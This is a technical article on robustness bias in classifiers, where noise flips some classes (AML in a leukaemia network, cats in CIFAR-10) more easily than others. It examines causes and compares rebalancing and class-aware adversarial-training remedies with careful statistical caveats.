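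The size of the score is less stable. When Naseer's group trained ten networks with each of several methods for rebalancing the leukaemia data, the average B_R ranged from 0.12 to 0.24 across methods, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.08. A difference of 0.05 between two single networks would therefore mean little.

### What to report

No single score replaces the counts behind it. A report on robustness bias should give:

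- the kind of noise and its bound, with results at several bounds if possible;
- for each class, the number of inputs tested, the number correct without noise and the number that noise can flip;
- the wrong classes to which those inputs flip, since some errors cost more than others;
- a confidence interval for each flip rate and a test of the gap between classes;
- the number of unresolved inputs in each class, and the flip rates if all of them are safe or all of them can flip;
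- the share of counterexamples in each class that people judged to be false, where people can judge them;
- the range of results across several retrained networks, alongside the result for the network that will be used.

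## Finding out why one class is more fragile

Once an audit has shown that one class is easier to flip, the developers will want to know why, because a fix for one cause may not work for another. More AML samples would help the leukaemia network if it was trained on too few, but they might not help much if AML and ALL patients have similar readings on the five genes.

Comparing the classes is rarely enough to identify the cause, because they usually differ in several ways. AML is rarer than ALL in the training data, its training samples all come from adults, and its gene readings may be higher. To separate these possible causes, the developers have to change one of them, retrain the network several times and see whether the gap in robustness changes.

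### Unequal class counts

If one class is more common than another, a classifier makes fewer mistakes overall by moving its decision boundary towards the rarer class. Suppose two normally distributed classes have means four standard deviations apart, with 27 inputs of one class for every 11 of the other, as in the leukaemia training set. The boundary with the fewest errors is 0.22 standard deviations from the midpoint, on the rare class's side. Noise of half a standard deviation flips 6.6% of the correctly classified inputs in the rare class and 3.0% of those in the common one. With equal counts, the best boundary is at the midpoint and noise flips both classes at the same rate.

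Naseer's group tested whether this would happen with the leukaemia network. They randomly deleted samples from the ALL class until the two classes were the same size, then trained a new network with the same design and settings. They repeated this several times with different deletions. Under noise, every new network was still more likely to misclassify AML than ALL.

So unequal counts can't be the whole explanation, although they may be part of it. The group also trained ten networks after such deletions. Their average B_R was 0.17, compared with 0.22 for the original data. That drop may be chance, because the ten scores had a standard deviation of 0.07 and the group gave no spread for the original figure. Copying AML samples until the counts matched left B_R at 0.22.

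Deleting samples also shrinks the training set from 38 to 22, which could change the gap by itself. It would be fairer to compare against networks trained on 22 samples in the original ratio, about 16 ALL and 6 AML. Reversing the ratio, with 5 ALL and 11 AML samples, would be an even better test. If counts matter much, more flips should then go from ALL to AML.

The group also found bias in a network trained on Iris, a standard set of flower measurements with equal numbers of three species. The network's B_R was 0.47, but the test set had only ten flowers per species. Three flips in one species and none in the others would give a score of 0.43, and three random flips would all fall in the same species 9% of the time. The large gaps on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of training images per class, are much better evidence that bias doesn't require unequal counts.

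Unequal class sizes can do much more damage when a classifier has to resist noise. In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied linear classifiers for two normally distributed classes with the same spread. One of their examples has four strong inputs and 48 weak ones, and one class is 7.4 times as common as the other. The best ordinary classifier misclassifies less than 0.1% of each class. Even when there is no noise, the best classifier for withstanding a certain level of noise misclassifies half of the rare class and almost none of the common one.

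This happens because the noise in the example can overwhelm the weak inputs, so the robust classifier ignores them. It then has less evidence about each case and relies more on which class is common. Hu and colleagues examined only clean accuracy, but their formulas also give the effect of noise. Worst-case noise of the size the classifier was designed for flips 87% of the correctly classified cases in the rare class and 0.6% in the common one. Hu and colleagues also found that unequal class sizes have a very different effect when extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, so the size of the effect in real data is hard to predict.

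### How densely the samples cover each class

After the equal-count experiment, Naseer's group proposed redefining a balanced dataset as one whose classes have about the same density. A class's density is the average number of samples per unit of volume in its region of input space. A class with more varied inputs would therefore need more samples.

However, classes with equal density can still differ in tolerance. In the two-class example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the wider class needs twice as many samples to match the narrower one's density. The boundary with the fewest errors is then at 4/3, which gives the classes equal accuracy but, as shown earlier, leaves the narrower one more than twice as easy to flip.

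Density is also very hard to measure when there are many inputs. A class that is twice as wide as another on each of the five genes fills 32 times the volume, so it needs 32 times as many samples to be equally dense. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values, so a class 1% wider on every value would need about 19 trillion times as many.

Even with five genes, 38 samples are too few to estimate the volumes. A simple way to estimate a class's volume is to measure the box between its lowest and highest reading on each gene, but larger samples tend to include more extreme readings. If AML and ALL had the same normal distribution on five independent genes, the box around 27 ALL samples would typically have about three times the volume of the box around 11 AML samples. ALL would then seem less densely sampled than AML, despite having about 2.5 times as many samples.

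A class can also have gaps that its average density doesn't show. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) discusses an argument by Jo and Japkowicz that unequal class sizes do harm mainly by leaving small, poorly sampled clusters within a class. The leukaemia training set has an obvious gap of this kind, because all the children had ALL and all the adults had AML. A network that had partly learned to tell children from adults would tend to place children with AML close to ALL, and deleting samples from the ALL class would not correct this.

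A first check would be to compare the noise tolerance of the children and adults with AML in the test set, but there are too few patients for the result to be conclusive. Even if all three patients whose classification can flip under ±20% noise were children, chance alone would produce that result at least a quarter of the time.

### Varied classes

*Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* distinguishes data imbalance, which is only about how densely the classes are sampled, from "hardness imbalance", which also covers the classes' shape and position. A class may be harder to learn because its members vary a lot. *To be Robust or to be Fair* gives the best-known mathematical account of how this variation could lead to unequal results.

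The theorem concerns two equally common classes, +1 and −1, whose inputs each consist of d independent values. Every value has mean η in class +1 and −η in class −1. The standard deviation is σ in class −1 and Kσ in class +1, with K greater than 1, so class +1 varies more. The classifier is linear, and noise can change every value by up to ε, which is smaller than η. The proof has four main steps.

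1. Every value is equally informative, so the best linear classifier gives them all the same weight. It adds them up, adds a constant b and answers +1 if the result is positive.
2. The fewest errors occur where the two classes have equal density. Solving for this point gives b = g(η), where

g(η) = ((K² + 1) / (K² − 1)) × dη − K × √(4d²η² / (K² − 1)² + dσ²q)

and q = 2 ln K / (K² − 1).

3. Worst-case noise lowers every value in class +1 by ε and raises every value in class −1 by ε. Designing a classifier to withstand it is therefore the same problem with the means at η − ε and −(η − ε), and the best constant is g(η − ε).
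4. The function g increases with η, so the robust classifier has a smaller constant and answers −1 more often. Its clean error is therefore higher on the varied class and lower on the compact one.

This result covers only errors on inputs without noise. The effect on noise tolerance is easy to calculate for the earlier two-class example, where class A is compact and class B is varied.

| Classifier | Clean errors, A and B | Correct inputs flipped by noise of 0.5, A and B |
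|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors without noise | 4.8%, 12.1% | 7.8%, 6.6% |
| Fewest errors under noise of 0.5 | 2.8%, 14.9% | 5.2%, 7.7% |

The compact class is slightly easier to flip under the ordinary classifier, but robust training makes the varied class easier to flip. So a varied class is not always the more fragile one, even in the theorem's setting.

The theorem also predicts that robust training will reduce clean errors on the compact class, but on CIFAR-10 adversarial training increased them in every class. An extended version of the model adds many weak inputs that noise can overwhelm. In this version, robust training increases errors in both classes, but more in the varied class. Neither version covers non-linear networks or more than two classes.

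Hu and colleagues objected that earlier analyses of this kind used specific parameter values, so their conclusions might not hold more widely. In Hu and colleagues' model, classes with equal spread and counts lose the same amount of accuracy when the classifier has to resist noise. A gap between classes must therefore come from some difference between them.

Evidence from real images without added noise fits the idea that varied classes are harder to classify. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* reports that the ImageNet classes with the lowest accuracy have the most varied features (the values a network computes just before its final layer). The paper also derives an upper limit on overall error that rises with the spread of each class, although actual errors may be far below it. *Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection* (2026) cites studies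 that linked a class's accuracy to the volume, curvature or number of dimensions of the region its images occupy inside a network. These links are correlations, and the paper notes that research on the causes is still limited.

### Classes that resemble each other

A class may also be fragile because another class closely resembles it. Benz and colleagues suggest this is why accuracy is low for cats and dogs on CIFAR-10. They found that the network mistook cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats, and that on CIFAR-100 most mistakes stayed within groups of similar classes.

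Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, tested the idea more directly. They removed all the dog images from the training data and retrained the network. Of 200 cat images that an attack had previously flipped to "dog", 119 now withstood the attack. This is good evidence that resemblance to dogs matters, but telling nine classes apart is also easier than telling ten apart. Removing an unrelated class instead, such as trucks, would show how many of the 200 images become robust for that reason alone.

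Cats' resemblance to dogs only partly explains why the network misclassifies them. In another test, the network misclassified 738 of 1,000 cat images under attack. Of those 738, it labelled 254 (34%) as dogs, 387 as other animals and 97 as vehicles. If resemblance to dogs were the only reason, far more of the wrong labels should have been "dog".

Some of the cat class's fragility also comes from the backgrounds in its photographs. Tian and colleagues noticed that the cat images that best withstood attack had plain white backgrounds, so they gave all 1,000 cat test images a white background. Accuracy under attack rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. The share of correctly classified cats that the attack flipped fell from 63% to 46%.

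A class may be fragile because its images vary widely or because they resemble those of another class, so an auditor needs to measure both. *DAFA* (2024) uses the features of an adversarially trained network to measure the variance within each class and the distance between class centres. But the network's training shapes these features, so a large variance does not prove that the original images were unusually varied. Ten classes are also too few to separate two related causes by correlation. Removing a similar class, or the most unusual images of the fragile class, would be a better test.

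### Adversarial training

Several studies in 2020 and 2021 found large gaps between classes in networks trained to resist attacks. *To be Robust or to be Fair* gives errors for all ten CIFAR-10 classes in two such networks, one with 18 layers and a wider one with 28. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a bound usually written as 8/255. The flip rates in the table are calculated from these errors.

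| Class | Clean error, ordinary training, 18 layers | Clean error, adversarial training, 18 layers | Correct images flipped, 18 layers | Correct images flipped, 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 73% | 70% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 68% | 70% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 59% | 56% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 54% | 48% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 45% | 55% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 41% | 35% |
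| Airplane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 38% | 35% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 37% | 37% |
| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 36% | 33% |
| Automobile | 1.8% | 6.1% | 30% | 26% |

Adversarial training widened the gap in clean accuracy, raising the clean error by 23.5 percentage points for cats and 2.9 points for ships. The flip rates also differ widely, so the gap under attack doesn't come only from clean errors.

It is less clear whether adversarial training widened the gap in noise tolerance. At 8/255, the attack fooled the networks with standard training on every image, so the test could not reveal any difference between their classes. Tian and colleagues report that the variance between classes on CIFAR-10 was 28 times as large after adversarial training as after standard training, but such a ratio is little evidence about tolerance unless the noise is weak enough for the standard network to get some images right.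 Nanda and colleagues did find robustness bias in networks trained without adversarial training. A fair comparison would use each image's distance to the decision boundary, or set the noise separately for each network so that both have the same average flip rate.

The strength of adversarial training also matters. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 with four noise bounds, then attacked each version at 16/255. The table shows accuracy under this attack.

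| Training bound | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Training against stronger noise nearly doubled accuracy on ships but lowered it on cats and deer. The version with the highest average accuracy was also the least robust on cats.

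This test used a simple single-step attack. With a stronger attack that takes many small steps, average accuracy rose from 3% to 24% as the training bound increased, and the standard deviation between classes rose from 2.6 to 12.4 points. Part of the increase in standard deviation was unavoidable, because class accuracies that are all near zero can't differ much. The declines for cats and deer in the table are better evidence that stronger training improves some classes while making others less accurate.

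Ma and colleagues also claim to prove, for a linear classifier and two normally distributed classes, that a larger training bound always widens the gap in robust accuracy. This is true if the more varied class is the weaker one under the test noise, but not in general. In the two-class example, test noise of 1.5 causes more errors in the compact class, and raising the training bound from 0 to 0.5 narrows the gap from 9.9 to 4.8 points.

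They explain the result using classes with equal spread, where the gap comes from a positive constant in their formulas. But if the classes are also equally common, symmetry puts the boundary midway between them, and there is no gap at any training bound. So this explanation can't account for CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally common. A difference in spread, as in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, is a more plausible cause.

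*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that cat and deer are still the most vulnerable CIFAR-10 classes under two common forms of adversarial training. Shah and colleagues found in 2026 that networks with higher overall robustness scores also tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. Some of that may again be because low scores leave little room for a gap.

### Whether the data alone are responsible

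Cat was the weakest class in most of Shah and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, which led them to suggest that a class's vulnerability comes from the data rather than from training. Tian and colleagues reached a similar view after testing four training methods against five attacks. Cat was the weakest class and automobile the strongest in all 20 combinations.

Benz and colleagues measured how far each class's accuracy was above or below the average in different networks, then compared these patterns using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns match exactly. On CIFAR-10, every pair of network designs scored above 0.93. Changing the optimiser, the learning rate schedule or another training setting made even less difference, with scores above 0.97.

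These results show that the data matter a great deal, but they don't rule out other causes. Shah and colleagues tested only networks trained to resist attacks, and Tian and colleagues used the same network design throughout. If a certain kind of training or design makes cats fragile, cats will be fragile in all the networks that share it. Benz and colleagues compared many designs, but they measured clean accuracy, not noise tolerance. On MNIST, their two network designs had a similarity of only 0.64.

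Which classes are fragile also depends on the network. In the table of CIFAR-10 classes, attacks flip dogs more easily than frogs in the 18-layer network, but frogs more easily than dogs in the 28-layer one. With about 1,000 test images per class, differences of 7 to 10 points are too large for the choice of images to explain, although chance in training may have contributed. The three MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues tested also differed in their noise tolerance for every digit.

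Which classes are at risk probably depends mostly on the data, while the network and its training affect how large the gap between classes is and how the less extreme classes rank. The weakest class can also change with the kind of noise, as it did in the corruption tests by Benz and colleagues. Cats are usually fragile, which is a good reason to check them first but doesn't replace an audit of the particular network.

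### Separating the causes in the leukaemia network

Testing the possible causes of the AML gap requires different experiments. The table lists the easiest ones first. The first needs no retraining, and the next two need only the existing samples.

| Change | Likely cause if the gap shrinks |
|---|---|
| Give each gene the same noise bound for every patient, in raw units | Relative noise gives AML patients larger changes |
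| Train on 11 ALL and 11 AML samples instead of 16 ALL and 6 AML | Unequal counts |
| Replace some adult AML training samples with AML samples from children in the test set | Poor coverage of AML |
| Add genes that separate the two diseases better | AML and ALL have similar readings on the present five genes |
| Use a different network design with the same samples | The network design |

More than one change may shrink the gap, because causes can reinforce one another, as unequal sample counts and robust training do in the example from Hu and colleagues. Any samples moved into the training set must be removed from the test set in every comparison, so that all the networks are tested on the same patients.

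Each version needs many retrained networks. If B_R has a standard deviation of 0.07 between networks, as it did after the group's deletions, a difference in average B_R must exceed about 0.06 to be detected reliably with ten networks per version. With 50 per version, the limit falls to about 0.03. Networks this small train so quickly that there is no good reason to stop at ten.

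## Making tolerance more even

Noise tolerance becomes more even when a fragile class gets harder to flip, but also when a sturdy class gets easier to flip. A remedy that only weakens the sturdy class doesn't make any class more tolerant, so developers need to check how a remedy affects every class, with and without noise. Remedies that take little effort and are easy to undo are a sensible place to start.

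### Moving the boundary without retraining

The simplest remedy is to add a constant c to the leukaemia network's AML output. This increases every AML patient's lead by c and reduces every ALL patient's lead by c. ALL patients can lose some of their lead because ALL tolerates at least 20% noise, compared with 11% for AML. If c is too large, though, the network will misclassify some ALL patients even without noise.

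In the example with two normally distributed classes, evening out the flip rates makes the clean errors differ. Moving the boundary from 4/3 to 1.74 changes the flip rates under noise of 0.5 from 12.2% for A and 5.3% for B to 6.9% for both. The clean errors, which were both 9.1%, become 4.1% for A and 13.0% for B. The flip rates are also equal only near that noise size. Noise of 2 still flips 59% of A and 37% of B.

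### Adding and removing training samples

If one class has fewer samples than another, developers often even out the counts before retraining. With the 27 ALL and 11 AML training samples, they could do this in four common ways:

- Random undersampling deletes 16 ALL samples.
- Random oversampling copies AML samples until there are 27.
- SMOTE creates new AML samples. It takes an AML sample x and one of its nearest AML neighbours x′, and places a new sample at x + u(x′ − x), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.
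- ADASYN works like SMOTE but creates more new samples around AML samples that have many ALL neighbours.

SMOTE and ADASYN create new samples only by interpolating between existing ones. All 11 AML training samples came from adults, so neither method adds any information about AML in children.

Naseer's group designed UnbiasedNets, a method that uses the results of a noise audit to determine how many samples each class needs. It can also place new samples slightly outside the range of the existing ones.

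1. Search for noise that flips the trained network's test inputs, and record the share of each class that flips. The group used noise of 1% to 40% and searched for up to five minutes per input.
2. Find the lowest and highest training value of each feature in each class, then widen this range by the network's noise tolerance.
3. Where the ranges of two classes overlap, cut out the overlap. Ranges of 2 to 8 and 7 to 10 become 2 to 7 and 8 to 10. If one range lies inside the other, cut only the wider one.
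4. Tighten the ranges of the features whose values cluster most closely, to limit the influence of outliers.
5. Draw new samples at random from these ranges. The number for each class depends on its flip rate divided by the lowest flip rate of any class.
6. Group similar samples within each class and keep one from each group, which removes near-duplicates.
7. Compare the correlations between features with those in the original data. If they differ too much, generate new samples and check again.

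Cutting out the overlaps keeps new samples away from values that both classes share, but inputs with those values are often the easiest to flip. The rule for the number of samples also fails if one class never flips, because it then divides by zero. This happens with ALL, which never flips under noise of up to 20%.

The group compared the methods using B_R, its score for the largest gap in flip ratios. Each entry, except for the original data, gives the average and standard deviation for ten networks.

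| Training data | B_R, leukaemia | B_R, Iris |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2228 | 0.4732 |
| Random undersampling | 0.1710 ± 0.07 | 0.5042 ± 0.11 |
| Random oversampling | 0.2213 ± 0.07 | 0.8059 ± 0.36 |
| SMOTE | 0.1452 ± 0.08 | 0.7709 ± 0.72 |
| ADASYN | 0.2434 ± 0.06 | not suitable |
| UnbiasedNets | 0.1236 ± 0.05 | 0.4906 ± 0.15 |

UnbiasedNets had the lowest average on leukaemia. Its advantage over random oversampling is 3.6 times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in training. Its advantage over SMOTE is 0.02, less than the standard error of 0.03, and could easily be luck. The comparison with the original data is also weak, because the figure of 0.2228 appears to come from a single network.

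The improvement is small. If noise never flips ALL, the fall in B_R from 0.2228 to 0.1236 means that the flip rate for AML drops from 18% to 11%, a difference of about one of the 14 AML patients in the test set. UnbiasedNets also uses flips among the test patients to decide how many samples to add, so measuring the final bias on the same patients may understate it.

Parts of the method may work as well as the whole. B_R fell slightly more when the group only generated AML samples than when it used the full method, and it fell even more when the group only removed near-duplicates from the ALL samples. The group still prefers the full method because deletion alone leaves less data for training.

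UnbiasedNets brought no improvement on Iris. Oversampling and SMOTE did much worse, but the comparison was unfair to them. The classes in Iris are equal in size, so the researchers first deleted half the data at random to make them unequal, then used these two methods to rebalance what was left.

UnbiasedNets failed on the MNIST digits. Many pixels are dark in some images of a digit and light in others, so their ranges cover almost the whole brightness scale. Sampling each pixel separately therefore produces images that look more like static than digits. The correlation check did not help, because the correlations already differed by thousands of per cent between the real training and test images.

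Synthetic images are more useful when they come from a good image generator. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, a 28-layer network trained with a million generated images had a robust accuracy of 33.8% on its worst CIFAR-10 class, compared with 25.8% for a 34-layer network trained without generated images, although the training methods also differed. No comparable generator exists for data from 11 leukaemia patients, so collecting more AML samples, including some from children, would be a better use of effort.

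### Penalising the gap during training

Developers can also change what training minimises. It normally minimises a classification loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Nanda and colleagues add a penalty for unequal tolerance:

classification loss + α × RB(P, τ)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and RB(P, τ) measures the gap in safe inputs between group P and the rest. Calculating exact distances during training would take too long, so the penalty uses DeepFool's linear estimate.

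They tried this on three networks for CIFAR-10 and three for UTKFace, where the groups were races. Their plots show the groups' distance curves moving closer together, for example with cats in a small CIFAR-10 network. They say this mitigated the bias "to some extent" but give no table of scores, so it is hard to weigh the benefit against any loss of accuracy.

The penalty can also shrink without making any image safer. Suppose 60% of correctly classified cats and 90% of the other images are safe. Making the other images as fragile as the cats would bring the penalty to zero. Misclassifying fragile cats would also reduce it, because the penalty is computed only on correctly classified images. If there are 100 correctly classified cats and the network starts to misclassify 30 of the fragile ones, the safe share rises to 60 out of 70, or 86%. The classification loss discourages both outcomes,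 but the penalty can outweigh it when α is large.

Tiny changes in the network's weights usually don't change how many inputs are farther than τ from the decision boundary, so gradient-based training needs a smooth substitute for that count. Training can also increase the estimated distance without moving the real boundary, so developers should check the result with an adversarial attack or a verifier.

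*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* sets training margins according to how much each class's features vary. The method is meant to even out accuracy on noise-free inputs, so its effect on noise tolerance needs a separate test.

### Weights and noise sizes for each class

Adversarial training normally minimises the average loss on attacked images, with every image counting equally. Many newer versions give each class its own weight. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* writes their general form as

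w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 + … + w_K R_K

where R_k is the average loss of class k under attack, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. A larger weight makes errors on that class more costly.

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* gives a simple rule for adjusting the weights after each pass through the data:

new w_k = w_k + η × (R_k − average R) / (largest difference from average R)

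Suppose three classes have losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 1.0, and their weights all start at 1. With η = 0.05, the weights become 1.05, 0.98 and 0.97. Only their relative sizes matter, so they don't have to add up to 1.

Developers can also train a fragile class against larger noise, which tends to push the decision boundary farther from that class. In the same paper's version of this method, the noise bound for a class can range from 0.98 to 2 times the usual bound.

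Earlier methods used these two adjustments in different ways. Fair Robust Learning (FRL), from *To be Robust or to be Fair*, starts with a robust network and changes the weights and noise sizes of classes that do poorly. CFA, from 2023, adjusts the training noise and other settings for each class using accuracy on validation images. WAT, also from 2023, shifts the weights during training to concentrate on the class with the highest loss. DAFA, from 2024, adjusts weights and noise sizes between similar classes, such as cats and dogs.

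ABSLD, a method first published in 2024, trains a small network to match the probabilities that a larger robust network assigns to each class. These probabilities serve as labels, and ABSLD adjusts them by class. A label that is 95% "cat" has a stronger effect on the small network's training than one that is 65% "cat", so ABSLD makes labels sharper for classes with high losses and smoother for the rest.

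A preliminary experiment tested the effect of the labels without the larger network. When every label assigned 80% to the correct class, accuracy under attack was 24.2% and 30.9% on the two hardest classes. Using 95% for hard classes and 65% for easy ones raised these figures to 30.2% and 39.1%, while average accuracy rose from 52.1% to 52.4%.

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, using 18-layer networks and noise of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard combination of four strong attacks. TRADES is a common form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. RSLAD trains a network to learn from a larger robust one and treats all classes the same.

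| Method | Clean accuracy: average, worst class | Accuracy under AutoAttack: average, worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.0%, 63.9% | 46.4%, 16.8% |
| TRADES | 81.5%, 67.6% | 48.2%, 25.9% |
| FRL | 82.3%, 64.6% | 46.5%, 28.1% |
| CFA | 78.6%, 63.6% | 50.4%, 26.7% |
| WAT | 81.1%, 69.4% | 46.0%, 29.5% |
| DAFA | 82.1%, 67.6% | 48.1%, 29.0% |
| RSLAD | 82.9%, 66.3% | 51.3%, 25.5% |
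| ABSLD | 83.0%, 68.1% | 50.3%, 31.0% |

The size of these gains depends on the baseline. All the class-aware methods score far higher than standard adversarial training on the worst class, but CFA scores less than a point higher than TRADES. The fairest baseline for ABSLD is RSLAD, since both learn from a larger network. ABSLD scores 5.5 points higher than RSLAD on the worst class and one point lower on average.

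*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* objects that most earlier methods set the weights by rules of thumb, separately from training the network. Its own method, CODAT, finds the weights that make the total loss as large as possible while staying within a fixed distance of equal weights. It then trains the network to minimise that loss. If the distance is the chi-squared divergence, with a limit ρ small enough to keep every weight positive, a standard result gives this largest loss as

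average class loss + √ρ × standard deviation of the class losses

The network therefore has to reduce both the average loss and the spread between classes.

### Penalising the pattern of errors

The weakest class in training may not be the weakest in testing. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* found that FRL and FAAL, a 2024 method that also reweights classes, made this mismatch worse. The paper proposes a penalty that doesn't require choosing a weight for each class.

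Training penalises the spectral norm of a confusion matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. Each column represents a true class, and its entries are the shares of that class's images that the network assigns to each wrong class under attack. Each column's sum is that class's error rate, and the largest sum is the worst-class error. For ten classes, the worst-class error can be at most √10 (about 3.2) times the spectral norm. In a million random matrices, this ratio never exceeded 1.16, so reducing the norm should usually reduce the worst-class error.

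The entries are based on counts of errors, which don't change smoothly with the network's weights, so training uses the average loss on the misclassified images instead. The paper applied the penalty to already trained 34-layer CIFAR-10 networks for two passes through the data, compared with 80 for FRL. TRADES-AWP is a version of TRADES that also disturbs the network's weights during training.

| Further training | Starting from TRADES: average, worst class | Starting from TRADES-AWP: average, worst class |
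|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5%, 23.2% | 56.2%, 25.8% |
| FRL | 50.0%, 35.4% | 46.5%, 27.7% |
| FAAL | 52.5%, 35.4% | 53.9%, 37.0% |
| Spectral penalty | 53.4%, 35.6% | 54.5%, 37.6% |

These figures are again for AutoAttack. The spectral penalty and FAAL are practically tied on the worst class, since their results differ by two and six images out of 1,000. Both do much better than the starting networks. With a million generated images and a 70-layer network, the spectral penalty raised worst-class accuracy from 35.1% to 39.3%, while average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7%.

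Datasets with more classes remain much harder. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the penalty raised worst-class accuracy from 0% to 4%, or two images out of 50. On CIFAR-100, with an 18-layer network, ABSLD averaged 5.6% on the weakest ten classes, compared with 3.7% for RSLAD, so an attacker could still flip almost every image in those classes.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports gains from DPLS, a method that applies extra regularisation to images that are hard to learn. Accuracy under attack rose in the five harder CIFAR-10 classes as well as in the five easier ones (airplane, automobile, horse, ship and truck). Accuracy for cats could still have fallen while the average over the harder classes rose, so a buyer should ask for the result for each class.

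### How much the other classes lose

The average and worst-class figures give a minimum loss for the other classes. Starting from TRADES-AWP, the spectral penalty lowered the average by 1.7 points, or a total of 16.9 points across ten classes. The originally weakest class gained at least 11.8 points, so the other nine must have lost at least 28.7 points in total, an average of 3.2 points each. Starting from TRADES, the minimum average loss for these nine classes is only 0.4 points.

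FRL did much worse when it started from a TRADES-AWP network. Worst-class accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, while the other nine classes lost an average of at least 11 points by the same calculation. The gap between classes shrank mainly because the stronger classes got worse.

Robust accuracy can also rise through better clean accuracy rather than greater tolerance. In the 70-layer network, the spectral penalty raised clean accuracy on the worst class from 75.4% to 80.2%. If the same class was weakest with and without the attack, its flip rate fell only from 53% to 51%. In an 18-layer network trained from scratch, the same calculation gives flip rates of 69% with TRADES and 50% with the spectral penalty, which is a real improvement in tolerance.

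A weighted sum of class losses never rewards a network for doing worse on a strong class, because every weight is positive or zero. A penalty on the gap between the best and worst classes can, and so can a score that subtracts this gap. Shah and colleagues propose one such score, the average class score minus λ times the gap. With ten classes, lowering the best class's score by 0.10 lowers the average by 0.01 and narrows the gap by 0.10, so the overall score rises if λ is above 0.1, even though no class has improved. Their worst-class score doesn't have this problem, and they suggest requiring it to exceed a threshold chosen for the application.

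### When equal accuracy reduces tolerance

Making clean accuracy more equal across classes can bring inputs closer to the decision boundary. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* proves this for two equally common, normally distributed classes with unequal spread. Under conditions that the two-class example meets, the boundary with the fewest clean errors lies between the one that gives equal accuracy and the one that best withstands noise.

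| Boundary in the two-class example | Clean errors, A and B | Average error under noise of 0.5 | Correct inputs flipped, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (equal accuracy) | 9.1%, 9.1% | 17.1% | 12.2%, 5.3% |
| 1.66 (fewest clean errors) | 4.8%, 12.1% | 15.1% | 7.8%, 6.6% |
| 1.92 (fewest errors under noise) | 2.8%, 14.9% | 14.6% | 5.2%, 7.7% |

Equal accuracy gives both the highest error under noise and the largest gap in flip rates. The paper also proves that equal accuracy gives the smallest average distance to the boundary. This is because the average distance from a set of points to a boundary is smallest when half the points lie on each side, and equal error rates in two equally common classes produce this split. In the example, though, the average distance is 2.13 at the first boundary and 2.16 at the last, so it hardly reflects the difference in flips.

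The paper found a similar conflict in image networks when it penalized unequal losses between groups. As the penalty was strengthened, accuracy became more equal, but overall error on clean images rose and the estimated distance to the decision boundary fell sharply. That estimate was the difference between the two highest output probabilities, so its fall may partly reflect lower confidence. Attacks provide more direct evidence. On UTKFace, they caused up to 9% more flips in the networks trained with the penalty. The conflict remained when the paper combined the penalty with adversarial training.

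Its proposed remedy is to cap the loss that any one input can contribute. With ordinary losses, a few inputs far on the wrong side of the boundary can have a large influence on where it ends up. The "ramp loss" is

min(1, max(0, 1 − y f(x)))

where y is +1 or −1 for the true class and f(x) is the network's output. It never exceeds 1, however far away the input is. In the paper's tests, it reduced errors under attack in networks trained for equal accuracy, but it only eased the conflict.

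### Retesting on fresh data and new noise

Developers need to test a remedy on data that played no part in choosing it. They should use separate validation data to set the class weights, the strength of any penalty and when to stop training. Worst-class robustness fluctuates a lot during training, so anyone who uses the test images to pick the best stopping point will probably pick one that scored well by chance.

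The leukaemia data contain only 72 patients, too few to set many aside for testing. Developers could divide the patients into several groups, train on all but one and test on the group left out, then repeat this until each group has been used for testing. Each time, they would need to select the genes and generate any synthetic samples without using the test group.

The retest should start with the noise from the original audit and then add kinds of noise that training did not use. In the comparison of 18-layer networks, CFA had higher worst-class accuracy than FRL under a common multi-step attack (33.3% versus 31.7%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (26.7% versus 28.1%). For a laboratory classifier, the new noise should include repeated measurements from the instrument, preferably taken on different days.

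Shah and colleagues' score is quick to recalculate after each training run, but sharper or smoother training labels can change it just by changing the network's confidence. Developers who use a method like ABSLD, which adjusts labels in this way, should measure tolerance with attacks or a verifier instead.

Testing the old and new networks on the same inputs gives the clearest comparison. For each class, the developers count the inputs that have become safe and those that have become fragile. They exclude inputs that either network misclassifies without noise and report those separately. If the remedy made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely.

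This test needs more leukaemia patients. At ±20% noise, only three patients are fragile under the original network, all with AML. Even if a remedy made all three safe and no other patient fragile, chance would produce a result that one-sided a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). At ±40%, making all eight fragile patients safe would give p = 0.008, but noise that large may never occur in the laboratory.

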